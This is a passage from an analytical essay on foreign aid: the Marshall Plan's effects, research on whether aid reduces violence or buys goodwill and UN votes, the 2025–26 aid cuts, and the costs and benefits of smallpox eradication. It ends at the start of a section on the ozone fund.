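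American officials did not simply get their way, as their dealings with France show.

| Period | American demand | French response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 | Stop financing the budget by inflation | A ceiling of 200 billion francs on central bank advances |
| Spring 1948 | End the deficit and the advances that covered it | None |
| Summer 1948 | Same demand | Higher taxes, higher postal rates and controls on credit |
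| Autumn 1948 | Pass a balanced budget for 1949 | A lower ceiling of 175 billion francs and limits on spending |

Eichengreen and Uzan found no quarter in which France fully met the American target or the Americans suspended its counterpart funds, although Vincent Auriol, then president of France, remembered a refusal to release them in 1948. Both sides knew that a harsh cut in funds might bring down a moderate government and help the Communists. Even so, American pressure seems to have kept French deficits smaller than they would otherwise have been.

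The conditions attached to aid had the most influence where the government was weak. In Greece, every important economic decision needed approval from American officials. Britain was too important an ally to coerce and had little need of its counterpart funds, so Washington could only lobby against the nationalisation of steel and perhaps delay it. Pressure to open trade was more successful than pressure over budgets, partly because it was harder for voters to see who would lose.

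Some statistical evidence also suggests that the counterpart funds helped growth. In one calculation by Eichengreen and Uzan, aid worth 2% of national product raised output by 4.6% the next year if the government also spent the matching local currency on production, and by only 0.3% if it did not. But American officials tended to release the funds to governments that had already brought inflation under control, and those economies would probably have grown faster anyway.

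Spain gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the plan. The United States excluded Franco's dictatorship, and Spain did not open its economy until 1959, when a reform programme supported by the International Monetary Fund raised growth by almost one percentage point a year. Spain therefore liberalised without Marshall aid, but a decade late. That delay can't all be attributed to the lack of aid, because Franco's Spain differed from France or the Netherlands in many other ways. Even De Long and Eichengreen concluded that the plan at most "tipped the balance" in countries that already leaned towards markets.

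If the Marshall Plan did speed up European integration, the eventual benefit may have been large. Crafts reports an estimate that integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20% by the mid-1970s. Few people would attribute all of that gain to the Plan, but even a tenth of it would match the Plan's estimated effect through investment.

### Roads, railways and study tours

Comparing whole countries is difficult because they differ in many ways. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) instead compares provinces within Italy, using records of 14,912 projects that the plan paid for. More promising provinces might have attracted more money, so the comparison had to rely on differences in aid that were unrelated to a province's prospects.

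Italian provinces bombed more heavily from early 1944 later received more reconstruction money, though they had been no richer or more industrial before the war. Until Italy surrendered in September 1943, Allied bombers attacked its large industrial cities. From early 1944 they mainly supported the armies fighting their way north, so the damage depended on where the front line and German supplies happened to be. A province with 1,681 more tons of bombs, a typical difference, received about 22% more reconstruction money than the average.

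The extra money raised production of the main crops by between 10% and 20%. Farms bought far more tractors, and the number of farm workers fell by about a fifth as people moved into industry and services. Output of fruit that spoils quickly tripled, while output of nuts, which keep for months, did not clearly change. Better transport is therefore a likely cause, since faster delivery matters more for crops that spoil quickly. The gains also appeared only after the first new roads and railways opened, nearly ten years after the first air raids.

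These results seem to contradict the earlier view that Europe had already repaired its infrastructure. By the end of 1946, Western Europe's railways were loading almost as much freight as in 1938. But in Italy, American surveyors still classed 77% of roads and 44% of railways as unusable in the late 1940s. The most heavily bombed fifth of Italian provinces also went beyond repairs, spending 80% of their grants on new infrastructure, such as second railway tracks and wider roads, compared with 2% in the least bombed fifth.

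Provinces that received more money did better than others in the same region, but some of their gains may have come at their neighbours' expense, so this comparison can't measure how much the plan added to Italy's total income. The results also suggest that studies ending in the early or mid-1950s missed some of the benefit, because the roads had barely opened by then.

The plan also paid for European managers and workers to visit American factories, a scheme that lasted ten years and cost $300 million. The scheme's founder claimed that productivity gains of 25% to 50% were common afterwards, but nobody had set up a comparison group. In Britain, industries that sent study teams improved no faster than industries that did not. Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) found better results in Italy. It used an unexpected American budget cut to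 compare firms that went on the trips with eligible firms that lost their places. Firms that sent managers had higher sales and productivity for at least fifteen years, while firms that received new machines improved only briefly.

### Communism and the division of Europe

Congress voted for the plan largely to keep communists from taking control of Western Europe, and they did not take control there. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) reports the common view that the aid helped weaken communist parties by improving morale and stability.

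The dates make it hard to believe that the Marshall Plan kept communists out of power in France and Italy by making people richer. Communist ministers left both governments in May 1947, before Marshall gave his speech. In Italy's election of April 1948, the Christian Democrats beat an alliance of Communists and Socialists by 48% to 31%, but Truman had signed the aid bill only two weeks earlier, too late for the programme to have raised incomes. The promise of aid and the threat of losing it may have helped. The United States had sent Italy interim aid that winter, and Marshall warned Italians that a communist government would get nothing more. But the Catholic Church also campaigned hard, the CIA secretly paid for some of the Christian Democrats' campaign, and the communist coup in Czechoslovakia that February had frightened many voters.

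Many people still voted communist as Western Europe grew more prosperous. The French party won about a quarter of the vote in 1951, and the Italian party's share rose from 19% in 1946 to 23% in 1953. The aid probably did more to help moderate governments survive than to change their opponents' minds, and that may have been enough for American purposes.

Marshall's offer formally included the Soviet Union. Its terms required governments to disclose detailed information about their economies, coordinate their plans and accept American influence over their policies. Eichengreen and Uzan doubt that Washington seriously expected Moscow to agree. If Moscow had agreed, Congress would probably have refused to pay. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov walked out of the talks in Paris in July 1947, and Moscow then forced Czechoslovakia to withdraw its acceptance of an invitation to take part.

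In *The Marshall Plan: Dawn of the Cold War* (2018), Benn Steil treats the plan as above all a political success and argues that it also made a military alliance necessary. European recovery depended on rebuilding Germany, which alarmed the French, and Western Europeans would not integrate their economies without American protection from both Germany and the Soviet Union. The North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, followed in April 1949.

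Others hold the plan partly responsible for the danger that NATO had to meet. Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe argued in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy?* (2005) that the plan's terms left Stalin little choice but to refuse, and helped to divide Europe. Stalin did tighten his hold on Eastern Europe soon afterwards. But the two sides were already far apart on Germany, the most important question between them. Marshall himself traced the plan to the failure of talks in Moscow in the spring of 1947, when the Soviet government would not support rebuilding German industry.

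The security benefit is therefore very uncertain. The plan was cheap at $13 billion if it prevented a communist government in Rome or Paris, but if it also hastened the crackdown in Prague and the Berlin blockade, that counts against it. The United States certainly still had to pay for weapons, since four fifths of the foreign aid that Congress authorised for 1952 was military. The plan may even have committed the country to more military spending by giving it more to defend in Europe.

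### Borrowing the name

Politicians have since wanted a new Marshall Plan for many other causes. In 1999, campaigners for cancelling about $130 billion of poor countries' debt called their proposal "a Marshall Plan for the poor". A reporter quoted in The American Interest (2018) said the name was attractive because Congress despised foreign aid, and calling a handout a Marshall Plan turned it into "a noble effort".

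The Marshall Plan had advantages that most of its successors lack. The recipients already had skilled workers, courts, property laws and long experience of markets. They faced an adversary that American voters could see. The United States could afford to fund the whole programme and wanted to do so. De Long and Eichengreen, writing as the Soviet Union was collapsing, doubted that aid would work as well in places where the state had spent decades punishing entrepreneurs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (1997) raised similar doubts and put the cost of an equivalent programme at $88 billion in 1997 prices.

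Crafts thought that supporters of a Marshall Plan for Africa either did not mean the phrase literally or misunderstood what the original involved. They probably imagined much more money than about 2% of GDP, and few of them wanted to attach free-market conditions.

The European Union's recovery fund of 2020 resembles the Marshall Plan more closely. It offered €750 billion in grants and loans after the Covid-19 pandemic and released most of the money as governments met agreed targets. Like the Marshall Plan, it supported a group of countries with working institutions. Italy's original allocation from the fund's main programme was €191.5 billion, nearly 11% of its 2019 GDP, while its Marshall aid had come to 11.5% of its 1948 GDP. But almost two thirds of Italy's allocation was loans. The EU's members also borrowed jointly to pay for the fund, so no outside power financed it or imposed its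 own conditions.

The Marshall Plan is a much poorer model for tackling climate change, although Brookings, a Washington research institute, invoked it for that purpose in 2022. The United States could withhold cotton from a government that broke its promises. A climate fund can withhold money, but a country that refuses to cut emissions still benefits from other countries' cuts. Cutting emissions also takes decades, while Marshall aid had an end date that helped to get it through Congress.

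In 2025 the news site Axios used the term "AI Marshall Plan". Whether the comparison is useful depends on what a government would pay for. Computing power is like American cotton in that a supplier can provide it in instalments and stop if the recipient breaks the agreement. But once a method for testing AI systems is published, everyone has it, so a government that wants to set conditions has to attach them to something else.

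### What carries over to shared goods

The Marshall Plan is poor evidence that countries will share the cost of a global public good. It avoided free riding among donors because it had only one large donor, the United States. Its members bargained over how to divide American money, which was unpleasant but gave each of them a reason to take part. When ten governments must each contribute to a disease laboratory, each has an incentive to stay out and let the others pay.

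The Marshall Plan's growth record is also the wrong way to judge spending on a shared good. Faster growth in Austria did not by itself make Americans safer. A disease surveillance programme could be worth the money if it stopped an epidemic, even if it did not raise a country's income.

Some of the plan's methods could still be useful. A commitment for several years let governments plan further ahead than quarterly relief did, and it would do the same for a country deciding whether to hire and train laboratory staff. Making recipients examine one another's requests gave the donor information it would have struggled to collect itself. A fund for disease surveillance could do this too, by fixing the total and asking a region's health ministries to agree on where the laboratories should go.

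The plan also worked best where a fairly small payment supplied the one thing that was missing. Europe had factories and workers but lacked dollars, and the bicycle firm needed only its ball bearings. Before paying for a shared good abroad, a donor should find out whether the country lacks one thing or nearly everything. If a country has trained scientists and a working health service but no money for sequencing machines, buying the machines may be enough. If it also lacks the scientists and the health service, the Marshall Plan gives little reason to expect quick results.

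## Whether aid makes the donor safer

Any estimate of the Marshall Plan's security benefit rests on guesses about elections and coups in a handful of countries. Researchers studying more recent aid often have better data, such as an army's records of attacks in each district or opinion polls from dozens of countries. But most measure whether a place became less violent, its people came to like the donor, or its government voted with the donor. Few have tested whether these changes made people in the donor country safer.

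### Reconstruction money in Iraq

The United States spent at least $29 billion rebuilding Iraq from the 2003 invasion to the end of 2007. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, tested whether the money reduced attacks on American, allied and Iraqi government forces. They reasoned that insurgents depend on their neighbours' silence, because neighbours often know who is planting bombs and soldiers can prevent most attacks if warned in time. If the government repairs the water supply, and residents expect to lose it if the insurgents take over, more of them will pass on what they know.

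The three researchers compared spending with attacks in each of Iraq's 104 districts, for every half-year from 2004 to 2008. They focused on about $3 billion spent on local projects, nearly all of it through the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which let American officers pay for things like wells and school repairs.

The researchers compared changes in each district's spending with changes in its attacks, and found that each extra dollar per resident went with about one fewer attack per 100,000 people. A simple comparison between districts shows the opposite, with about two more attacks per 100,000 people for each extra dollar per resident, but it is misleading because officers spent most where they expected trouble.

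The projects had no measurable benefit from 2004 to 2006, but in 2007 and 2008 an extra dollar per resident prevented about 1.6 attacks per 100,000 people over half a year. The average over the whole period was 59 attacks per 100,000 people each half-year. A dollar each for 100,000 people is $100,000, so preventing one attack cost about $63,000.

Small projects did much better than large ones. These estimates cover all five years.

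| Type of spending | Attacks prevented per 100,000 people by an extra dollar per resident | Implied cost of preventing one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' projects of up to $50,000 | 5.3 | $19,000 |
| Officers' projects above $50,000 | 0.8 | $126,000 |
| Other reconstruction | None detected | n/a |

The bottom row covers most of the money, about $22 billion of the $25 billion in the project records.

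Soldiers, rather than wells, may have reduced the violence. In 2007 the United States also sent more troops to Iraq, in what became known as the surge, and moved many of them from large bases into small outposts among the population. Berman and colleagues found much the same result after leaving out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went. They gave more credit to the new tactics, which helped officers find out what residents wanted.

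This is still not experimental evidence, and the same programme did not work everywhere. Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* found that the officers' spending had no discernible effect on violence in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009.

### A programme that attracted attacks

The Philippine government's main anti-poverty programme from 2003 to 2008 had a budget of $180 million, financed by the World Bank. Villagers met to propose small works, such as a road or a clinic, and they elected representatives to decide which to fund. A typical municipality received about $150,000 in each round, or 15% of its annual budget, and most went through three rounds.

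*Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compared violence in municipalities that narrowly qualified for an aid programme in the Philippines with violence in those that narrowly missed out. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified. Municipalities just either side of the cut-off were about equally poor, so a difference in violence between them was probably due to the programme. The data came from the Philippine armed forces' own reports of more than 21,000 incidents.

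Municipalities that barely qualified for the programme suffered between 0.07 and 0.11 more casualties a month than those that barely missed out, a difference about as large as the sample average of 0.08. The two groups had been almost equally violent in the year before the programme began. If the effect was the same in all 184 municipalities that took part, the programme caused between 470 and 720 extra casualties in three years.

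Most of the extra violence came in the six months before the programme officially started, when officials were explaining it to residents and no money had arrived. Insurgents started most of these incidents, and government forces suffered most of the casualties. Communist and Muslim separatist groups were responsible, while criminal gangs did not become more violent. This suggests sabotage, because a gang would have as much reason as a rebel group to steal the grant, but only rebels lose supporters when people see the government doing something useful. In the version published in 2014, Crost, Johnston and Felter also described their results as consistent with sabotage. They could not rule out extortion, since rebels might attack early to frighten mayors into paying them later.

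The attacks sometimes achieved their purpose. Several municipalities declined to take part, and the agency running the programme dropped others because it feared for its staff.

### Food aid and civil war

Both of those studies compared places within one country. *Aiding Conflict*, by Nunn and Qian, compares countries that receive American food aid, using changes in the US wheat harvest to test whether the aid affects civil war. After a good harvest, the United States has more surplus wheat to give away, and countries that receive food aid nearly every year tend to get more of it. American weather should have no other effect on wars in those countries. So if fighting increases more in regular recipients than in occasional ones after good harvests, food aid is a plausible cause.

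The published version covered 125 countries from 1971 to 2006. *The Perils of Panel IV Estimation* (Christian and Barrett, 2021) summarises the result as a 0.3 percentage point increase in the chance of conflict for every extra 1,000 tonnes of food aid. The result seemed believable because armed groups can steal food on the road and then sell it or feed their fighters with it.

Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett think the method was at fault. Wheat harvests and civil wars both rose and fell in long swings, which can easily coincide in a few decades of data. Comparing regular with occasional recipients doesn't solve this if wars became more common among the regular recipients for some other reason during the decades of large harvests. Their *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2024) showed that such coincidences can make an irrelevant variable look like a strong cause. An earlier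 version, Christian's *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, tested the method on reshuffled and simulated data. The method could produce the same finding when aid had no effect on conflict, or even when aid reduced it.

The criticism removes the best-known evidence that food aid causes civil war, but it does not show that food aid is harmless. Studies of single countries therefore matter more, because they rely less on national trends that happen to coincide.

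Zürcher (2017), in *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?*, reviewed 19 studies of aid in countries with civil wars. Fourteen covered places within Afghanistan, Iraq, Colombia, the Philippines or India, and the other five compared countries. Zürcher concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that it reduced violence mostly where the government already had fairly secure control. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which assesses the reliability of such reviews, has low confidence in this one. Studies of five countries with active insurgencies are also weak evidence about aid to a peaceful country such as Malawi. Bitzer (2025), in *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics in Africa*, still described the evidence as mixed and the studies as hard to compare.

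### Why small, guarded projects do better

Differences in how the programmes were run help explain why the findings from Iraq and the Philippines differ. In Iraq, American officers could agree on a small project with a village and finish it before insurgents had time to react, and they had soldiers nearby. The Philippine programme announced its plans months ahead, which gave rebels a target and plenty of warning, and a civilian agency ran it without coordinating closely with the security forces.

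*Modest, Secure, and Informed* (Berman, Felter and colleagues, 2013), a second study of Iraq, compared several American programmes and added data on where troops were stationed. The officers' small projects again did best. Spending by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, had no measurable effect on violence overall.

The number of soldiers nearby made a large difference. With no battalion in a district, an extra dollar per resident on small projects prevented an estimated 1.5 attacks per 100,000 people, too few to distinguish from zero. With four battalions, the estimate was about 6.3. The contrast was even clearer for a USAID scheme that provided jobs and training. An extra dollar of this spending was associated with about three more attacks per 100,000 people with no troops present, and between two and three fewer with two battalions.

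Expert advice also helped. Small projects were almost three times as effective in districts with a provincial reconstruction team, which included civilian specialists in fields such as farming and public health. The researchers take this as evidence that residents cooperated because they valued what was built. If jobs alone had kept young men from fighting, it would not have mattered much whether a project was well chosen.

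The researchers also think aid works better when a community can lose it. An officer can cancel a village's next well if the village hides bomb-makers, but can't take back a power station once it is built. This part of the argument has weaker support, because the researchers used project size to infer which projects were conditional.

Cash paid to families may avoid some of the danger, since there is no building site to attack. Crost, Felter and Johnston's *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (2016) reports on a randomised experiment in the Philippines. Villages whose poor families received payments had substantially fewer conflict incidents in the first nine months than villages that had to wait. The families had to keep their children in school and take them for health checks, but did not have to inform on anyone.

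Aid and military force worked better together in Iraq, whereas James Mattis's remark about ammunition treated them as alternatives. Aid is therefore a poor way to reduce the number of soldiers needed where an insurgency is already under way. It is also hard to spend much money on projects this small, which received about $1.30 per resident in an average half-year, compared with more than $30 for other American reconstruction in Iraq.

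### Goodwill

Aid might also protect a donor by making people abroad like it, so that their governments find it easier to cooperate. The best-known test concerns the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush launched in 2003 to pay for HIV treatment and prevention, mostly in Africa.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (2014), by Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood, used surveys from many countries and found that American HIV funding substantially improved opinion of the United States. It attributed this to the aid being targeted, sustained, effective and visible. Because Washington might have given more to countries that already liked the United States, the study relied on differences in funding that came from the severity of each country's epidemic. The method is valid only if a severe epidemic affects opinion of the United States solely through aid.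 This is open to question because the worst epidemics were in southern and eastern Africa, where people may have had other reasons to like or dislike America.

*Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), by Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler, reached a similar conclusion by comparing opinion near aid projects within 38 African countries. American projects appeared to increase support for the United States, while Chinese projects did not increase support for China and may have reduced it. *In Aid We Trust* (2017), by Tahir Andrabi and Jishnu Das, found a lasting effect in Pakistan. Four years after the 2005 earthquake, people who lived near the fault line, where many foreign relief workers had arrived, trusted Europeans and Americans markedly more than people who lived farther away.

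This goodwill makes a donor safer only if it changes what somebody does, and there is some evidence that it can. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* (2012) examined decisions by 58 countries in 2003 and found that governments whose citizens thought better of American foreign policy committed more troops to the war in Iraq. The effect on their UN votes was small. But the study measured opinion of American foreign policy, and a person can be grateful for HIV drugs and still oppose that policy. Aid can also improve opinion without reducing violence. Crost and colleagues cite an experiment in Afghanistan in which village aid increased support for the government but did not reduce insurgent attacks, at least in the early results.

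### Buying votes

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. Council members vote on sanctions and the use of force, so a country's goodwill becomes more valuable to the United States when it joins. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compares the aid countries received while on the council with the aid they received while off it.

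American aid to a country rose by 59% when it took a two-year seat on the UN Security Council, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. For a typical developing country, the extra American aid was about $16 million a year, or about $45 million in years with a major diplomatic crisis. The increase largely disappeared when the country left the Council. Poverty does not rise and fall with Council terms, so it is hard to explain the increase except as an attempt to gain influence.

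The study shows what the United States was willing to pay, but not whether it got anything in return. In 1990 Yemen, then on the UN Security Council, voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution passed anyway, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid to Yemen. Buying a vote with aid makes the donor safer only if the vote changes the result and that result improves the donor's security.

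*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, offers better evidence of influence in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. It covered 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid increased voting with the United States. Grants and money paid straight into a government's budget had the most effect. But most Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the kinds of aid that seem to buy votes are the ones a corrupt ruler can most easily misuse.

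### When the motive is political

Aid given for a political favour may also do less for the recipient's economy. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (2017), by Sebastian Galiani and colleagues, provides a benchmark. It covers 35 countries that became too rich for the World Bank's cheapest loans. Other donors tended to cut their aid at the same time, and growth slowed. From that slowdown, the researchers estimated that aid worth an extra 1% of national income raised growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points a year. This is larger than most estimates of the Marshall Plan's investment effect, and other researchers have found smaller effects of aid or none.

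Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring then tested in *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (2018) whether the donor's motive affects how much aid helps growth. They again used the Security Council, where African countries take their seats largely by rotation, so a country's turn has little to do with how its economy is doing. Aid committed while a country was on the council did significantly less for growth than other aid to the same kinds of countries.

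A donor that needs a vote quickly may fund a weak project or ignore theft that it would normally punish. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010) that over four years, the economies of elected members shrank by 3.5% relative to those of similar countries, and that the members became less democratic. Council membership brings more than aid, so these effects can't be attributed to aid alone.

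A government that judges aid by its security return can't take the growth estimate from ordinary aid and add the political benefit on top. Suppose an official claims that a $50 million grant will win a friendly vote and also make the country stable by creating jobs. If she chose the country for its vote, she should expect the grant to create fewer jobs there than it would elsewhere.

The finding applies to short-term favours and should not be extended to all strategic aid. Congress had strategic reasons for the Marshall Plan, but it committed money for several years to governments that could use it well. PEPFAR also had diplomatic supporters, but it chose most of its countries by the size of their epidemics.

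### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Donors have recently cut aid. The Trump administration, which wanted aid to serve American interests more directly, cancelled most of USAID's programmes in early 2025 and closed the agency that July, moving what remained to the State Department. US aid fell by 56.9% in a year, the largest annual cut by any country on record. According to Malay Mail's *Global aid plunges 23pc to record low in 2025* (2026), Germany became the largest donor for the first time, although it had also cut its aid.

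| Donor | Change in aid, 2024–25 (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | −56.9 |
| Belgium | −22.0 |
| Germany | −17.4 |
| France | −10.9 |
| United Kingdom | −10.8 |
| Netherlands | −4.9 |
| Norway | +1.7 |
| Spain | +10.7 |

The figures for the European donors come from Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters*. In February 2025 British Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for higher military spending. The link between aid cuts and defence spending is looser in other countries, since their governments were also trying to reduce deficits.

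Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, total aid fell from $229 billion in 2023 to $165 billion in 2025, a drop of 28%. Some of the drop came from the end of exceptional spending on Covid-19 vaccines, refugees and Ukraine, but Devpolicy Blog reports that the largest part of the 2025 fall came from donors' core budgets. These totals are preliminary, and IISD's *ODA in historic decline* gives December 2026 as the expected date for final figures.

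The OECD expects net aid to be $152 billion in 2026 and to fall further by 2028, to about 10% below its 2025 level. Devpolicy's forecast for 2028 is lower, at $136 billion. The OECD has been too optimistic before. It predicted that aid would fall by between 9% and 17% in 2025, according to El País' *La ayuda al desarrollo registra el mayor desplome de su historia* (2026), but it fell by 23%.

The projected cuts are steep in areas where donors usually justify aid on security grounds. The OECD projects that aid to the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara where several governments are fighting jihadist groups, will fall by 35.6% between 2024 and 2026. Aid against malaria could fall by as much as 59.6% and aid against tuberculosis by 57.2%. Malawi, which gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, could lose half of its bilateral health aid. But the OECD mostly calculates such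 figures by assuming that each donor will divide its smaller budget as it did in 2024, so the figures can't show whether donors protected the programmes that matter most for their own safety.

### Deaths, projected and counted

The most widely quoted estimate of how many deaths the USAID cuts could cause comes from a 2025 paper in *The Lancet* by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues. They compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 with the USAID funding each received, and estimated that the agency's work had prevented about 91 million deaths. They projected that the cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five.

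The figure of 14 million deaths is a projection, and most of those deaths would still be in the future. It assumes that the past relationship between funding and mortality was causal, that the cuts are deep and lasting, and that other donors and recipient countries do not fill much of the gap. Its range is wide, from about 8 million to 20 million. The true number could be far below 14 million, though even that would be a terrible loss of life.

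People have directly observed programmes closing, charities dismissing staff and organisations leaving some countries altogether, El País reports. Carsten Staur, who chairs the OECD's aid committee, called the consequences "potentially deadly" for people with no other source of help, but his warning is not a measure of how many people have died.

Counting deaths will be difficult, partly because of the aid cuts themselves. Many poor countries don't register every death, so researchers estimate child mortality by asking mothers in household surveys. USAID was the main funder of the largest such programme, the Demographic and Health Surveys, until it ended its support in 2025. Other donors later paid to continue some of the work.

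### What a sudden stop could do to conflict

Although aid may sometimes increase violence, the Philippine study gives no reason to think that ending it would bring peace. The violence there came when rebels heard about a programme and largely faded once it was running. Cancelling the programme halfway through would not undo the earlier deaths, and might convince residents that the government breaks its promises.

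In *Foreign Aid Shocks as a Cause of Violent Armed Conflict* (2011), Richard Nielsen and colleagues found that severe drops in aid between 1981 and 2005 made new armed conflicts significantly more likely. The researchers argue that a government that loses aid has less money for soldiers and for buying off opponents, so rebels can demand more. The government could promise them a share of future revenue, but the rebels know it may break that promise if the aid returns, so they have a reason to fight while it is weak. However, donors may have cut aid because they saw a war coming. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing similar countries, but they could not observe everything donors knew.

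The closure of USAID should allow a better test. Washington cancelled programmes worldwide within weeks, for reasons that had little to do with conditions in any one district. Researchers can therefore compare places that relied heavily on the agency with nearby places that did not, before and after January 2025. They will have to account for other causes, because USAID often worked in areas that were already becoming more dangerous, and European donors were cutting aid at the same time. A year or two of data may also miss slower effects, such as a police force that collapses when nobody pays its salaries.

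In October 2026, SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* warned that aid cuts could have serious consequences for political stability. The older evidence makes that fear reasonable, but a rise in fighting after the cuts would not be enough to confirm it, because armed conflict had been increasing for years before 2025.

### Whose safety?

The best-demonstrated security benefit in this research was to American soldiers. Figures from Berman and colleagues imply about 169,000 attacks in Iraq between 2004 and 2008. About 3,700 American troops died there in those years, or roughly one for every 45 attacks. If preventing an attack cost $63,000, saving one American life cost about $2.8 million. US agencies usually value preventing a death at several million dollars or more, so the officers' projects probably passed the security test in 2007 and 2008, even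 without counting any benefit to Iraqis. The calculation is rough because some of those troops died in accidents and attacks varied in how deadly they were. This benefit was also possible only because the United States had sent troops to Iraq.

The evidence that aid makes people in the donor country safer is much thinner. Joseph Young and Michael Findley found in *Can Peace Be Purchased?* (2011) that aid for education, health, civil society and conflict prevention was associated with less transnational terrorism. That is closer to what a taxpayer wants to know than a count of roadside bombs. But the study compares countries over time, a method that proved unreliable in the food aid research, and no experiment supports the finding.

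A government can therefore claim with some confidence that visible, effective health aid wins goodwill, and that money can influence some UN votes. It has much less basis for claiming that general aid to poor countries prevents attacks on the donor's own citizens. Saving patients' lives was always a better reason to fund HIV treatment than any benefit to the donor.

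## What jointly funded international programmes have delivered

It is hard to show that general aid makes donors safer, partly because it has many aims. A programme with one aim is easier to judge, because an outsider can check whether smallpox is gone or how many missiles are left. The five programmes below supplied different types of shared good, and different groups of countries paid for them.

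| Programme | Shared good | Type | Main payers | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1967–79 | A world without smallpox | Weakest-link | Countries with smallpox, then rich countries | $298 million in all |
| Multilateral Fund, since 1991 | The ozone layer | Summation | Rich countries | $500 million every three years |
| Nunn-Lugar, from 1991 | Fewer and safer Soviet weapons | Weakest-link | United States | $8 billion over two decades |
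| IAEA technical cooperation, since 1958 | Fewer countries with nuclear weapons | Weakest-link | Richer members of the agency | $114 million in 2010 |
| CERN, since 1954 | Knowledge of particle physics | Best-shot | European governments | Over 1 billion Swiss francs a year |

### Smallpox

The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958. The World Health Assembly, where the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, agreed unanimously a year later but provided almost no money. About 30 countries stopped the disease over the next seven years, but it persisted in India, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1966 the Assembly voted, by a very narrow margin, to spend $2.4 million a year on a ten-year campaign. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing perhaps 1.5 to 2 million. The last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in October 1977,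 less than a year behind schedule.

Mark Miller, Scott Barrett and D. A. Henderson set out the costs and benefits in a chapter of Disease Control Priorities, a reference work on health in developing countries.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Benefit to developing countries, per year | 1,070 |
| Benefit to industrial countries, per year | 350 |
| International spending, whole campaign | 98 |
| Spending by countries with smallpox, whole campaign | 200 |

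The estimated ratio of benefits to costs is 483 to 1 for the $98 million of international money and 159 to 1 for the full $298 million. The ratios are so high because the benefit, $1,420 million a year, continues for ever. At a discount rate of 3%, which reproduces both ratios, that benefit is worth $1,420 million ÷ 0.03, or about $47 billion. The lower ratio is fairer, because the higher one leaves out two thirds of the cost.

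The benefit figures are rough estimates from *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign (1988). Henderson, who ran the campaign, helped write both works. About $1 billion of the yearly benefit to developing countries is the earnings of people who would otherwise have died, which the history extrapolated from a study of India. Even without those earnings, developing countries saved about $70 million a year on vaccination and patient care. Industrial countries saved $350 million a year, mostly because they no longer had to vaccinate people in case the disease arrived from abroad. Together, these savings would have repaid the cost of the whole campaign in under nine months.

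The official history judges that eradication could not have happened without the $2.4 million a year in international money. It is not a disinterested source, but the claim is believable, because seven years of trying without a budget had not achieved the goal. India had decided in 1959, for its own reasons, to eradicate smallpox, and had failed for lack of organisation. WHO's grant paid for people who could help with organisation. WHO had at most half a dozen medical officers working on smallpox before 1967, and eventually had more than 100 staff. They spread the discovery that teams could stop an outbreak by finding each case quickly and vaccinating the people around it, without vaccinating everybody. Of 21 countries in western and central Africa, 17 were free of smallpox within two years.

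Raising the money was still difficult. The United States was spending about $150 million a year on protection against smallpox, so eight months of savings from eradication would have covered the entire international bill. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) found that, in theory, donors had no reason to free ride on a project this profitable, yet financing proved hard and eradication "very nearly failed". According to the official history, the reasons were political: patients thank governments for treatment but not for prevention, and donors who planned in blocks of three to five years lost interest after five or six.

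The United States provided much of the funding for smallpox eradication and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine, according to the historian Erez Manela. Their cooperation shows that rivals can fund a shared good together, but it is a poor guide to the odds of eradicating other diseases. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only this one has succeeded. WHO's malaria campaign cost more than $2 billion and failed. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it had no animal host, it caused an obvious rash and its vaccine survived tropical heat.

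Polio lacks some of these advantages, since many infected people have no symptoms. Donors had spent over $3 billion trying to eradicate it by 2004, when leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused the vaccine because they believed it was contaminated. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it.

### The ozone fund

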